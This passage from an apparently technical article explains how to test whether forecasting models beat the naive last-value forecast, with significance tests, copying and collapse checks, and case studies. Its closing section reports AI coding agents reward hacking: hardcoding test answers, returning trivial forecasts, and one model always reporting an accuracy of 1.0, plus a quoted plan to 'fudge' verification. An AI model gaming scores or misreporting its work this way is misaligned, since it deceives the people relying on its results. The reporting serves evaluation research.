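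The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of attempts, so each of 20 configurations has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. This is strict when the configurations are similar. A better solution is to make every choice on validation data and use the test set once. If the developers change the model after seeing its test score, they need a new test period.

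The noise trial can also account for selection. If the program tries 20 configurations and keeps the one with the best test score, the trial should repeat the whole search on each artificial series. The skill measured on noise is then the amount the search produces by itself.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual test of whether chance explains a difference between two forecasts is the Diebold–Mariano test, which dates from 1995. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, set it out along with a correction for small samples. For n forecasts made h steps ahead, the steps are:

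1. For each forecast, compute the loss difference d_t, the reference's squared error minus the model's. A positive value favours the model. Absolute errors also work.
2. Take the average of the loss differences, d̄.
3. Compute their autocovariances, γ_j = (1/n) × Σ(d_t − d̄)(d_{t−j} − d̄), for j from 0 to h − 1. The first, γ_0, is the ordinary variance.
4. Estimate the long-run variance, ω² = γ_0 + 2(γ_1 + … + γ_{h−1}). For forecasts one step ahead, it is just γ_0.
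5. Divide the average by its standard error: DM = d̄ / √(ω²/n).
6. Multiply DM by √((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n), and compare the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

Step 4 is necessary because forecasts made several periods ahead overlap. Two five-day forecasts made on consecutive days have four days in common, so a shock on one of those days affects both errors. Treating the errors as independent would usually overstate the evidence that the gain is real.

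Suppose a model makes 250 daily one-day-ahead forecasts. Its squared error averages 0.5 less than that of persistence, and the long-run variance of the difference is 100. The standard error of the mean difference is √(100/250), or 0.632, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic is 0.5/0.632, or 0.79. The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold small-sample correction multiplies this by √(249/250), which leaves it at 0.79. At the 5% level, a two-sided test requires about 1.97 and a one-sided test for a gain requires 1.65. The two-sided p-value is about 0.43, so the test gives no evidence of a gain.

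The model may still be slightly better than persistence. A 95% interval for the average loss difference runs from −0.75 to 1.75, so it includes both a useful gain and a loss. If the average and variance stayed the same, the statistic would reach 1.65 only after about 1,090 trading days, or more than four years.

The test also detects a gain that comes from a single lucky day. The earlier model that copied persistence on 99 days out of 100 had a skill of 0.255, but its loss difference was zero on those 99 days. With only one nonzero difference and h = 1, the corrected statistic is exactly 1, however large the gain and however long the test period, so the model would fail the test.

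Long lead times and small samples can make the long-run variance estimate negative, in which case the test statistic can't be calculated. In simulations of forecasts six steps ahead, Harvey and colleagues found that this happened in about 20% of samples of 16 forecasts and over 40% of samples of 8. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but this makes the statistic infinite, so a worthless model with any positive average gain would pass. For an acceptance test, it is safer to count such a case as a fail. Harvey and colleagues recommend a version by Coroneo and Iacone, which uses a variance estimate that can't be negative.

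The standard test also assumes that the average loss difference is stable over time. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the test may miss a real difference in accuracy if the average changes, for example because a model helps only in a crisis. A plot of the running total of d_t makes such changes easy to see, because a steady gain appears as a steady climb and a lucky day as a single jump.

### The block bootstrap

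The block bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling the test results. It works directly on the skill score, so it needs no formula for the score's variance. With 250 days of results, the evaluator picks 25 starting days at random, copies ten consecutive days from each, and joins them into a new set of 250. Each copied day keeps both the model's error and the reference's error. The evaluator computes the skill score on the new set and repeats the process, perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores give an approximate interval for the skill.

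Copying whole blocks preserves most of the correlation between neighbouring days, which drawing single days would destroy, usually making the interval too narrow. Blocks should be at least as long as the lead time, and longer if the loss differences stay correlated for longer. A gain that is significant with only one block length is not convincing, so it helps to try several.

In the example of the lucky day, about a third of the resamples would leave that day out and have a skill of exactly zero, so the interval would include zero.

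If the test covers many series, each block should contain the same dates for all of them. Share prices often jump together, so 100 shares over 250 days provide far less evidence than 25,000 independent forecasts would.

### Models that contain the naive forecast

Many models contain the naive forecast as a special case. For example, a regression that forecasts the last value plus b times an indicator x reduces to the naive forecast when b is zero. If x is useless, the true b is zero, but an estimate from limited training data almost never is. The regression then adds noise to the naive forecast, so the regression has a higher expected squared error.

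*Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) shows that this biases the ordinary comparison against the larger model. Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra inputs were useless. A one-sided test at the 10% level should have favoured the larger model about 10% of the time, but without an adjustment it typically did so less than 1% of the time. A test this strict would often fail to detect an input that contains a little information.

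Their solution is to subtract an estimate of the noise from the model's squared error. For each forecast, compute

f_t = (y − ŷ_reference)² − [(y − ŷ_model)² − (ŷ_reference − ŷ_model)²]

and divide the average of f_t by its standard error. A value above 1.282 is significant at the 10% level, and a value above 1.645 at the 5% level. The test is one-sided because the only question is whether the larger model is better. In the simulations, useless inputs typically passed about 8% and 4% of the time, so the test is still slightly strict. For forecasts several steps ahead, the standard error has to allow for autocorrelation.

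When the reference is persistence, the formula simplifies to

f_t = 2 × (actual change) × (predicted change)

so the Clark–West test measures whether the model's predicted changes tend to go with the real ones. Take the model from the first section that adds random noise to the last value. Its MSE is 1.25 times that of persistence, and the adjustment removes exactly the extra 0.25. The noise has no relation to the real changes, so f_t averages zero and the test finds no information.

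A model can pass the Clark–West test and still be less accurate than persistence. Suppose persistence has an MSE of 100, the model has an MSE of 102, and the average squared difference between their forecasts is 6. The average f_t is 100 − (102 − 6), or 4, which would be significant over a long enough test period. The model's predicted changes contain information but are three times too large. Dividing them by three would lower the MSE to 99.3, but without that correction the model has a skill of −0.02.

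The Clark–West test is therefore useful to a researcher deciding whether an input is worth developing. Someone deciding whether to use the finished model needs evidence from the Diebold–Mariano test or the bootstrap that its actual error is lower. A reply on Estima's *DMARIANO*, a page for users of econometrics software, describes the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test as conservative for short lead times. If the test still favours the larger model, that is a good sign that the model is truly more accurate.

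### An audit of S&P 500 forecasts

Sitaula and Opitz audited an apparently successful method using most of these checks. They forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500 from nine inputs, including the latest close, market volatility, interest rates and unemployment. The training data ran from January 2006 to about September 2021, and the test covered the following 966 trading days, up to July 2025. They fitted the scaler to the training data and used validation data to choose the training settings.

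They tested five kinds of linear regression and 24 network designs, 12 of them LSTMs and 12 simpler recurrent neural networks (RNNs). They trained each network design 30 times, for a total of 720 runs. The table shows the design they chose to represent each family, with the mean and standard deviation over its 30 runs. The MSE skill is calculated from the RMSE figures.

| Forecaster | RMSE (index points) | Correlation | MSE skill against persistence |
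|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | 0.9973 | 0 |
| Three-layer RNN | 53.97 ± 0.31 | 0.9972 | −0.03 |
| Single-layer LSTM | 54.06 ± 0.56 | 0.9972 | −0.03 |
| Two-layer LSTM | 54.41 ± 0.50 | 0.9971 | −0.05 |
| Linear regression (lasso) | 54.63 | 0.9971 | −0.06 |
| Single-layer RNN | 56.27 ± 0.83 | 0.9970 | −0.12 |

No linear model beat persistence, and neither did the average run of any network design, despite a slight advantage for the networks because the researchers picked these designs by their test results. The correlations are almost identical, and every forecaster in the table would pass a threshold of 0.99. Extra layers had no consistent effect, as the best RNN had three layers and the best LSTM had one.

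For the significance tests, they averaged the forecasts of ten runs, which lowered the RMSE to 53.90 for the single-layer LSTM and 53.71 for the three-layer RNN. Both averaged forecasts were still worse than persistence, but not significantly so (Diebold–Mariano p = 0.178 and 0.250).

These results do not show that the networks are as good as persistence, because almost four years of daily data are too few to detect a gain of 1% or 2%. From the published figures, the standard error of the loss difference for the LSTM is about 59 squared index points, so a difference would have to exceed about 115, or 4% of the MSE of persistence, to be significant at the 5% level. The ordinary test is also conservative for models like these, which can nearly reproduce persistence from the latest close. A Clark–West test might show that the other inputs contain some information, though not enough to make these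 forecasts more accurate than the last value.

**How an RMSE of 55 becomes 34.** Sitaula and Opitz also explain how similar networks could have produced the impressive results in earlier papers. Many researchers smooth the price series with wavelets, which removes small, fast movements. Training on smoothed prices is legitimate if the test uses real ones, but some researchers smooth the test prices too, so they measure the error against prices that never occurred in the market. According to the audit, this lowers the RMSE by 10 to 20 points without improving the forecasts. Reporting the best of 10 to 30 runs lowers it by another 1 to 3 points.

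Together, these practices can lower a typical RMSE from about 55 to about 34. The second figure is rough because the audit gives no table of results for the inflated version. Persistence has an RMSE of 53.16 on real prices, so the apparent MSE skill relative to it rises from −0.07 to 0.59. That comparison is unfair because persistence would also have a lower error on smoothed prices. Many papers leave persistence out altogether, which is the third practice the audit criticises.

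The audit covers one index, one lead time and one split of the data. The researchers suggest repeating it with a rolling forecast origin and on other markets. They also recommend forecasting something easier to learn than the closing level, such as volatility.

### Where models do beat the naive forecast

A study by Beck and colleagues of several kinds of series makes it less likely that the negative result is peculiar to the S&P 500. They tested eight methods, ranging from standard statistical models such as exponential smoothing to LSTMs, transformers and XGBoost. None consistently beat the no-change (persistence) forecast on exchange rates and stock prices, but many beat it significantly on macroeconomic price indices, which are more predictable.

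Many of the methods succeeded on the price indices, so faulty code or a test too weak to detect any gain is a less likely explanation for the failures on exchange rates and stock prices. More likely, those series contain very little for a model to learn. Beck and colleagues conclude that ranking complex models against each other on such series means little. They also found that the machine learning methods lost more accuracy than the statistical ones on the highly volatile series.

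Earlier research on financial forecasts reached similar conclusions. *Movement-Prediction-Adjusted Naïve Forecast* (2024) cites Moosa's finding that as a financial series becomes more volatile, the RMSE of forecasting models rises faster than that of the naive forecast. Moosa and Burns argued that claims to have beaten the naive forecast on RMSE are often misleading and lack proper statistical tests.

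A gain on one kind of data is also weak evidence of a gain on another. The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) notes that a method that excels at forecasting electricity demand or retail sales may do badly on bond yields or exchange rates. A bank that wants to forecast bond yields therefore has to run these checks on bond yield data, prepared as its own specialists would use it.

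## Examining the forecasts themselves for copying or collapse

A model can have a significantly lower squared error than persistence without having learned anything about the future. At long lead times, it can do this by predicting the average every time. A score merges all the forecasts into one number, so evaluators have to look at the forecasts themselves to tell whether a model copies the last value or has collapsed to something near the average. Most of the checks need only three columns of data: the forecast, the outcome, and the last value observed when the model made the forecast.

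Plotting forecasts and outcomes together over time is the obvious first step, but the plot makes persistence forecasts look more accurate than they are. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that viewers judge the horizontal distance between the two lines, which is small when one is a delayed copy of the other, while the error is the vertical distance. In an example from *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), forecasts of a bank's share price looked almost perfect over the whole test period, and only a plot of a shorter period showed that they lagged behind the price.

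### Shifting the forecasts against the observations

To measure such a delay, the evaluator correlates the forecasts with the observations for the same dates, then with those one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on. When the shift equals the lead time, this gives the correlation between the forecasts and the last values observed when they were made. Persistence forecasts repeat those values, so a three-hour-ahead persistence forecast has a correlation of exactly 1 at a shift of three hours. The seasonal naive forecast reaches 1 at a shift of one season, so the shifts should run at least that far.

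In *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast*, Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta (2020) trained an LSTM to forecast the Dst index, an hourly measure of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field that drops sharply during a geomagnetic storm. The inputs were the past six hours of the index and of solar wind measurements. Six hours ahead, the LSTM had an RMSE of 9.57 nanotesla, against 11.86 for persistence, and a correlation with the observed values of 0.86, against 0.80. These scores were comparable to those of recently published models. But when the researchers plotted individual storms, the five-hour forecasts showed the start of a storm about five hours late, so the storm was already in the input data when the model forecast it.

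They measured the delay with dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that matches the points of two series while allowing for shifts and stretches in time. It matched 98% of the six-hour persistence forecasts to observations six hours earlier. It matched 40% of the LSTM's six-hour forecasts to observations six hours earlier, and only 8% to observations for the correct hour. The method takes more work than simply shifting one series, but it shows how much the delay varies.

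### Why a delay does not prove copying

A good forecast of a smooth series also resembles the last value. *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier* (Wildi, 2026) gives an example where the best possible forecast is known. Each value of the series is a weighted sum of the latest ten random shocks, with weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. For a forecast five steps ahead, five of the ten shocks have not happened yet, so the forecast with the lowest squared error uses only the other five.

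This forecast has a correlation of 0.86 with the present value but only 0.51, calculated from Wildi's formula, with the value five steps ahead. The shift check would therefore find the best match at a delay equal to the lead time, even though no forecast based on the same information has a lower squared error. Forecasting further ahead does not remove the effect.

Laperre and colleagues' LSTM is a less clear-cut case. Its MSE skill six hours ahead is 0.35 against persistence and about 0.27 against the blend of persistence and climatology, so it did get some information from its inputs, but it was still no use for warning of a storm's start. Wildi accepts a larger squared error to get forecasts with a shorter delay, which may be worthwhile for someone who needs to know about turning points early.

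### Scoring the predicted change

For the decisive check for copying, the evaluator subtracts the last observed value from both the forecast and the outcome, then plots or correlates the predicted changes against the actual ones. Persistence always predicts no change. As in the Clark–West test, a model that has learned something predicts changes that tend to go with the actual ones, even if its forecasts stay close to the last value.

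When Laperre and colleagues retrained their LSTM to forecast the change in the index from one hour to the next, its correlation with the outcomes was 0.63 one hour ahead, 0.39 two hours ahead and 0.17 six hours ahead, compared with 0.98, 0.95 and 0.86 for the original network, which forecast the index itself. Adding the retrained network's one-hour forecast to the last value of the index gives an RMSE of 3.22, lower than the original network's 3.73, so the retrained network was not a worse forecaster. Its correlations were lower because they exclude the correlation that comes from repeating the last value.

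On a series that returns to its average, though, this check can be fooled by a constant forecast. Take a series with mean 0, variance 1 and autocorrelation ρ at the lead time. If the forecast is always 0, the predicted change is −y_t. Its covariance with the actual change, y_{t+h} − y_t, is 1 − ρ, so the correlation is

(1 − ρ) / √(2(1 − ρ)) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

When ρ is 0, this correlation is 0.71. The constant forecast also predicts the direction of change well. For normally distributed values, a forecast with correlation r gets the direction right a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of the time (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*). With r = 0.71, always predicting the average of a series of independent random numbers therefore gets the direction right 75% of the time, because a high value usually precedes a lower one.

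The blend of persistence and climatology has the same correlation of √((1 − ρ)/2). Subtracting the blend's forecast, instead of the last value, from both the model's forecast and the outcome fixes this. Persistence, the average and any mixture of them then have a correlation of zero, or an undefined one if nothing is left after the subtraction. In Wildi's example, the best forecast has a correlation of 0.58 with the actual changes, hardly more than the 0.53 of a constant forecast. After subtracting the blend, the correlations are 0.29 for the best forecast and 0 for the constant one.

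### Measuring the spread of the forecasts

A model has collapsed when its forecasts barely vary. The usual measure is the spread ratio, the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes. It is 0 for a constant forecast and about 1 for persistence, which repeats earlier outcomes. A few extreme forecasts can inflate the standard deviation of a model that nearly always returns the same number, so the evaluator should also round the forecasts to the precision of the data and count the distinct values.

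Both calculations should be done separately for each series. If a model always predicts each shop's average sales, its forecasts have a large spread across 100 shops but none within any one shop. The seasonal cycle also has to be removed first. The ocean forecasts in *BG4Sea* (2026) have an R² near 0.8 at the sixth lead time, largely because the seasons account for most of the variance. Once the seasonal cycle is removed, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is below 0.34. *BG4Sea* also notes that the forecasts become smoother at longer lead times and miss the size of unusual values, and links this to training on squared error.

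Minimizing squared error flattens forecasts when the inputs are only weakly predictive. Suppose tomorrow's value will be either 10 above or 10 below the average, and the inputs point to the right one 60% of the time. When they point up, a forecast of +10 has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 20², or 160, while a forecast of 0 has an error of 100. The best forecast is the expected value, 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, with an error of 96. When they point down, the best forecast is −2. These forecasts are a fifth of the size of the real movements and never reach a warning threshold of −5, although half of the outcomes do.

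Wan and colleagues give the general rule. Multiplying a forecast with mean zero by a factor s gives a mean squared error of

s² Var(ŷ) − 2s Cov(ŷ, y) + Var(y)

which is lowest at s = Cov(ŷ, y)/Var(ŷ). With this scaling, the spread ratio equals the size of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. A forecast with a correlation of 0.3 should have 30% of the spread of the outcomes.

A spread ratio below 1 is therefore not a fault in itself and should be compared with the correlation. If the ratio is far below the correlation, the forecasts are too flat. If it is far above, they move too much, as persistence forecasts do with a ratio of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Training on absolute error does not change this when the outcomes are distributed symmetrically, because their median and mean are then the same.

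Wan and colleagues trained a small transformer to forecast the next hour's returns of 1,000 US stocks. Its forecasts were nearly flat. Across the stocks, their spread averaged only 2.7% of the spread of the real returns, and their correlation with those returns was 0.046. When the same network was trained on changes in trading volume, which are easier to forecast, the spread ratio was 39% and the correlation 0.53. These better results make a general fault in the network or code unlikely.

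Low predictability only partly explained the flat return forecasts, which were flatter than their weak correlation justified by a factor of about 1.7. When the researchers instead trained the network to maximise the correlation across stocks, the correlation rose to 0.124, so the inputs contained information that the flat forecasts had missed. The new forecasts were useful for ranking stocks, but their spread was 25 times that of the real returns, so they could not be used as estimates of a return.

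Pretrained models show a similar pattern. On 65 GIFT-Eval configurations where simple fitted models reached an R² of at least 0.3, the forecasts of TimesFM and Chronos had about three quarters of the spread of the outcomes. On the six configurations where the simple models had an R² below 0.05, the TimesFM and Chronos forecasts had less than 6% of the spread.

Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, points out that if price changes are unpredictable, the forecast with the lowest squared error is a flat line at the last price, or zero for returns. A price model that copies the last value is therefore making the same forecast as a return model that always predicts zero, so copying is a form of collapse. Computing the spread ratio for predicted changes as well as for levels helps detect this, because a copied price series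 has a ratio near 1 for levels and 0 for changes.

Andreoletti argues that larger networks can make forecasts worse because they reuse noise from the training data, which adds meaningless fluctuations around the flat line. On euro-dollar exchange rates, a transformer had larger errors than a simple linear model in a large majority of test windows. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against treating a flat forecast as a fault when it is the best one available, even though forecasts that fluctuate as much as the real series may look more convincing.

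If users act on a threshold, such as a drought index below −1, the evaluator should compare how often the forecasts cross it with how often the observations do. Forecasts that have shrunk towards the average cross it too rarely. If the model is meant to issue warnings, it is better to forecast the probability of crossing the threshold and issue a warning whenever that probability is high enough to justify one.

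### Altering the inputs

The checks so far use existing forecasts. If the evaluator can run the model, changing its inputs gives more direct evidence of which ones it uses.

The simplest experiment is to add a small amount to the last observed value, leave everything else unchanged and rerun the forecast. A persistence forecast shifts by the full amount, a blend that gives the last value weight ρ shifts by ρ times that amount, and a constant forecast doesn't change. The change has to be made at the start of the program, because some programs add the last value back after the network has run. A forecast that shifts by the full amount doesn't prove that the model ignores its other inputs, and for a random walk that shift is correct.

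The evaluator next shuffles the values of another input, such as rainfall, across test cases and measures how much the error rises. If shuffling all the inputs except the last value leaves the error unchanged, the model gets its accuracy from the last value alone. Closely related inputs should be shuffled together, since a model may lose little from shuffling rainfall if cloud cover still contains much of the same information. For comparison, shuffling the last value on a stationary series raises the squared error of persistence from 2σ²(1 − ρ) to about 2σ².

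The evaluator can construct a series that is easy to forecast, but not by copying the latest value. On a sine wave that repeats every 24 steps, the value 12 steps ahead is always the negative of the present one, so copying the present value gives an R² of −3. A pretrained model can forecast such a series directly. Other models need retraining on it, so for them the experiment tests whether the training code can learn a pattern, not what the finished model has learned.

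Testing on a sine wave doesn't detect a model that copies from further back, because repeating the previous cycle gives a perfect forecast. *Context parroting* (2025) describes a rule that copies an earlier stretch of the input, and proposes it as a baseline for pretrained models. According to the paper, a model that cannot beat this baseline on data from a physical system has arguably failed to learn the physics.

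*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tests for copying with a sine wave whose swings grow until the middle of the input and then shrink. The correct forecast is that they will keep shrinking, but the latest swings closely resemble some from the start, when they were still growing. Chronos copied what followed those earlier swings and forecast growth, while Chronos-Bolt made a fairly accurate forecast. When the wave only shrank, Chronos had no growing swings to copy and also got the trend right, so it could follow a decline but copied when the input contained a similar earlier stretch.

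The table lists what the main trivial predictors produce on a stationary series without a trend, where ρ is positive.

| Check | Persistence | Seasonal naive | Long-run average | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift with the best match | Lead time | One season | None | Lead time |
| Correlation with the last value | 1 | Depends on the series | Undefined | 1 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual changes | Undefined (no change predicted) | Depends on the series | √((1 − ρ)/2) | √((1 − ρ)/2) |
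| Spread ratio | 1 | 1 | 0 | ρ |
| Warnings issued | About as many as events | About as many as events | None | Too few |
| Response to adding 1 to the last value | 1 | 0, unless it is the value to repeat | 0 | ρ |

Shuffling other variables does not change any of these forecasts. Like the long-run average, a forecast that always predicts "no event" has zero spread and issues no warnings. The drift forecast looks like persistence plus a nearly constant step.

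### Drought forecasts for Bangladesh

Near-copying, collapse and real skill can all appear in the same set of forecasts. Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence*, forecast a drought index for the eight administrative divisions of Bangladesh. The index measures how far above or below normal for the time of year rainfall minus potential evaporation has been, summed over the past 3, 6 or 12 months. A value of −1 or below counts as drought.

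The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and covered 1980 to 2024. Ahnaf and Sarkar trained their models on months up to 2018 and tested them on the following six years. The 72 test months and eight divisions gave 576 test cases for each index and lead time.

They compared XGBoost with four neural networks. The convolutional network (CNN) looks for short patterns in the inputs, and the Bi-LSTM reads the input months forwards and backwards. CNN-BiLSTM combines the two, while CEEMDAN-BiLSTM first splits the index into faster and slower components. They trained each model with five random seeds, which set the networks' initial weights and other random choices. All five models forecast one month ahead. For two and three months ahead, they used XGBoost and the network they had selected for each index.

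Consecutive values of the 12-month index share 11 of their 12 months, so repeating the last value (persistence) gives an excellent forecast of the next. The month-to-month autocorrelation ρ is 0.93, so the formula 2ρ − 1 gives an expected R² of 0.86 for persistence. Its R² in the test was 0.850. The best model, the CNN, averaged an R² of 0.872, the highest in the study, but its skill against persistence was only 0.148.

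With such a strong reference, small differences between training runs become large differences in skill.

| Model, one month ahead | Lowest skill of five runs | Highest skill | Runs above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.085 | 0.190 | 5 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.025 | 0.191 | 5 |
| Bi-LSTM | −0.010 | 0.266 | 4 |
| CEEMDAN-BiLSTM | −0.154 | 0.087 | 2 |
| XGBoost | −0.131 | −0.030 | 0 |

At two and three months ahead, even the CNN beat persistence in some runs and not in others. Its skill ranged from −0.483 to 0.140 at two months and from −0.702 to 0.170 at three, so anyone who trained it only once could have reported either a success or a failure. At one month, the average of its five forecasts beat persistence significantly on the Diebold–Mariano test, but only two of the five runs did so individually, and the bootstrap interval for its skill included zero.

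The CNN's one-month forecasts had a correlation of 0.971 with the last value. In an analysis of its inputs, the past values of the index had the most influence and mainly pulled the forecast back towards normal. Ahnaf and Sarkar conclude that at 12 months the models had largely learned how fast an unusual value fades, which the blend of persistence and climatology also captures.

For the 3-month index, XGBoost's forecasts three months ahead had the highest skill in the study, 0.439, and the gain was statistically significant (Diebold–Mariano test, p < 0.0001). Yet XGBoost detected none of the 119 drought months. Four of its five runs never forecast a drought, and the fifth did so once, wrongly. The table compares forecasts three months ahead, and the models' values are averages over five runs.

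| Index | Forecast | R² | Skill against persistence | Drought months caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month | XGBoost | −0.115 | 0.439 | 0 of 119 | 0.2 |
| 3-month | CNN-BiLSTM | −0.283 | 0.355 | 0.2 of 119 | 1.2 |
| 3-month | Persistence | −0.989 | 0 | 22 of 119 | 112 |
| 3-month | Test-period average | 0 | 0.497 | 0 of 119 | 0 |
| 6-month | XGBoost | 0.158 | 0.372 | 42.6 of 156 | 20.4 |
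| 6-month | Bi-LSTM | 0.152 | 0.367 | 56.2 of 156 | 23.6 |
| 6-month | Persistence | −0.340 | 0 | 70 of 156 | 101 |
| 6-month | Test-period average | 0 | 0.253 | 0 of 156 | 0 |

A constant forecast equal to the test-period average would have had a skill of 0.497, higher than any model in the study. The reason is the weakness of the reference. The average has a mean squared error of σ² and persistence has one of 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the skill of the average against persistence is

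1 − σ² / (2σ²(1 − ρ)) = 1 − 1/(2(1 − ρ))

When ρ is close to zero, this is about 0.5. Values of the 3-month index three months apart share no months, and the R² of −0.989 for persistence implies a ρ of about 0.005. Any forecast that stayed near the average would have scored well.

A forecast of the long-run average would have scored somewhat lower than a forecast of the test-period average, which nobody knows in advance. XGBoost may have done little more than forecast the long-run average. Its R² of −0.115 is what a constant forecast would get if it missed the test-period average by about a third of a standard deviation. The negative R² is the warning sign because it means the model was less accurate than a constant forecast of the test-period average, even though its skill score was high.

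For the same index one month ahead, by contrast, the CNN-BiLSTM had an R² of 0.595, a skill of 0.408 and a spread ratio of 0.775. The spread ratio was almost the same as the model's correlation of 0.77 with the outcomes, so its forecasts were no flatter than minimizing squared error requires. It still identified only 42 of the 119 drought months on average, while persistence identified 66 but produced more than twice as many false alarms.

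The loss of information by the third month was foreseeable. Rainfall had a correlation of 0.51 with the 3-month index one month later and 0.54 two months later, but only 0.06 three months later, when that rain no longer counted towards the index. For the 6-month index, the correlation stayed between 0.38 and 0.45 up to five months later.

The Bi-LSTM showed genuine skill most clearly on the 6-month index. Its skill was 0.350, 0.367 and 0.367 at one, two and three months ahead, and all five runs beat persistence significantly at every lead time. At three months its R² was still positive, so it was also more accurate than a constant forecast. About 71% of its drought warnings were correct, compared with 41% for persistence, in a period when 27% of months were droughts.

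The Bi-LSTM's skill against persistence is steady, but its skill against the blend of persistence and climatology falls from about 0.27 at one month to 0.19 at two and 0.05 at three. These figures use an estimate of the blend's error based on the published R² values. The estimate favours the blend because it uses the test period's own average and autocorrelation. The blend would also have been poor at warning of drought. With a ρ of about 0.33 and a long-run average near zero, it would forecast a drought three months ahead only after the index had fallen to about −3. The Bi-LSTM's correct warnings are therefore better evidence than its skill score that its three-month forecasts contain useful information.

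Ahnaf and Sarkar report choosing the networks' input length for this index partly from test-period scores, which may have favoured the Bi-LSTM. XGBoost did not use that setting and had nearly the same skill as the Bi-LSTM at two and three months. When they compared the one-month forecasts for 2019 to 2022 with an index based on rainfall from 35 weather stations, the Bi-LSTM's skill fell from 0.374 to 0.121, so part of its advantage over persistence was specific to the ERA5 data.

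## How often language models game the score of machine learning code

In the drought study, trained networks drifted towards trivial forecasts because those forecasts had a low error. A language model that writes forecasting code can produce a trivial forecast without training anything. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and reads the results, often many times without human help. If it is told to reach an R² of 0.95 on a series with an autocorrelation of 0.98, it can pass with one line of code that returns the last value, which scores about 0.96.

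### Why an agent may deliver an empty model

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave their agents typical instructions: edit one Python file, run a scoring script, keep the change if the score improved, undo it if not, and repeat until time runs out. An agent following these instructions keeps a shortcut that raises the score even if it isn't a better model. For example, if a neural network has an R² of 0.95 and repeating the last observed value has an R² of 0.96, the agent keeps the code that repeats the last value.

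The easiest shortcut depends on the threshold. If a naive forecast passes, the agent needs only a trivial predictor. If no legitimate forecast can pass, the agent can still look up the answers or change the scoring. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* gives an example of a lookup. A model has to find the rule that determines which plants are toxic, such as having purple leaves, but it lists each plant with its label instead. The list passes a simple check but fails once the testers rename the plants.

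Language models seem to game a threshold much more often when they can't reach it honestly. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems with visible tests. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, for example ones that accepted only one of many correct answers. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, wrote test answers directly into its code on four of those nine problems, but on only one of the other 145. Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate. Requiring an R² of 0.95 for daily stock returns similarly sets a threshold that a model can't reach honestly.

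Trivial programs that pass a check are older than language models. Gabor and colleagues recount that GenProg, a program that evolved code by random changes, once had to repair a sorting routine. The check only tested whether the output was in order, so GenProg's solution returned an empty list. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a recent example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had to write a program that solves coding problems, but the one it delivered returned the same minimal program for every problem and always reported an accuracy of 1.0.

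### Four kinds of empty result

These cases are examples of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task it was meant to measure. But an agent can deliver an empty model for other reasons, and the final code may be identical.

| Kind of result | How the forecast becomes trivial | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate gaming | The agent returns the last value and calls it a trained model | The log shows that the agent recognised the shortcut, but the write-up hides it |
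| Undisclosed fallback | The network crashes, and the error-handling code returns the last value | The crash is in the log but not in the write-up |
| Honest mistake | The network has collapsed, or an input column is one row out of place | Neither the log nor the write-up mentions a problem |
| Honest report of no signal | Nothing beats the last value, so the agent submits that | The write-up gives the comparison and names the method |

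Some logs leave little doubt that the model was gaming the score. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by an AI safety institute, quotes a model's reasoning: "we could fudge by making analyze worthless and always verifying as true". Many logs are less explicit, and the absence of such a statement does not prove that the model made an honest mistake.

Honest mistakes are common enough to be a serious alternative explanation to deliberate gaming. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested two open-weight language models on multiple-choice questions about trends, seasonal cycles, anomalies and other features of time series. With access to both the raw numbers and Python, the better model answered 78.0% of one set of questions and 65.6% of another correctly, compared with 40.1% and 29.3% for random guessing. The agents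 often chose a suitable statistical test but misread its result. An agent that makes such errors could easily mistake a lagged copy of a price for a successful forecast.

The rates below come from related tasks and measure how often agents exploited patterns in the data, edited the scoring code or swapped the dataset. They are not estimates for forecasting code, because they do not cover agents that returned the last value or the average to meet a threshold. Returning the last value could be more common than these behaviours because it usually breaks no explicit rule. Concealment could be less common, since the last value is a respectable baseline that an agent can report openly.

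### Shortcuts in the data

BaitBench consists of three prediction tasks with artificial data. Each has 50 numeric inputs and 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. A fifth of the rows form a public test set, on which the agent can score its code any number of times. Prasad and colleagues removed the shortcut from a second test set, which the agent never sees.

- **Repeated sources.** Each row comes from a labelled source, such as a user or a device. The inputs explain 40% of the variance in the target, a fixed offset for each source explains another 40%, and the rest is noise. A model that learns only the general pattern can reach an R² of 0.4. Averaging the four training rows from the same source gives about 0.75, but the hidden set has only new sources.
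- **Near-duplicates.** Every public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target. Copying that target gives an error of zero. On the hidden set, which has no such copies, even the best model has an RMSE of about 0.8.
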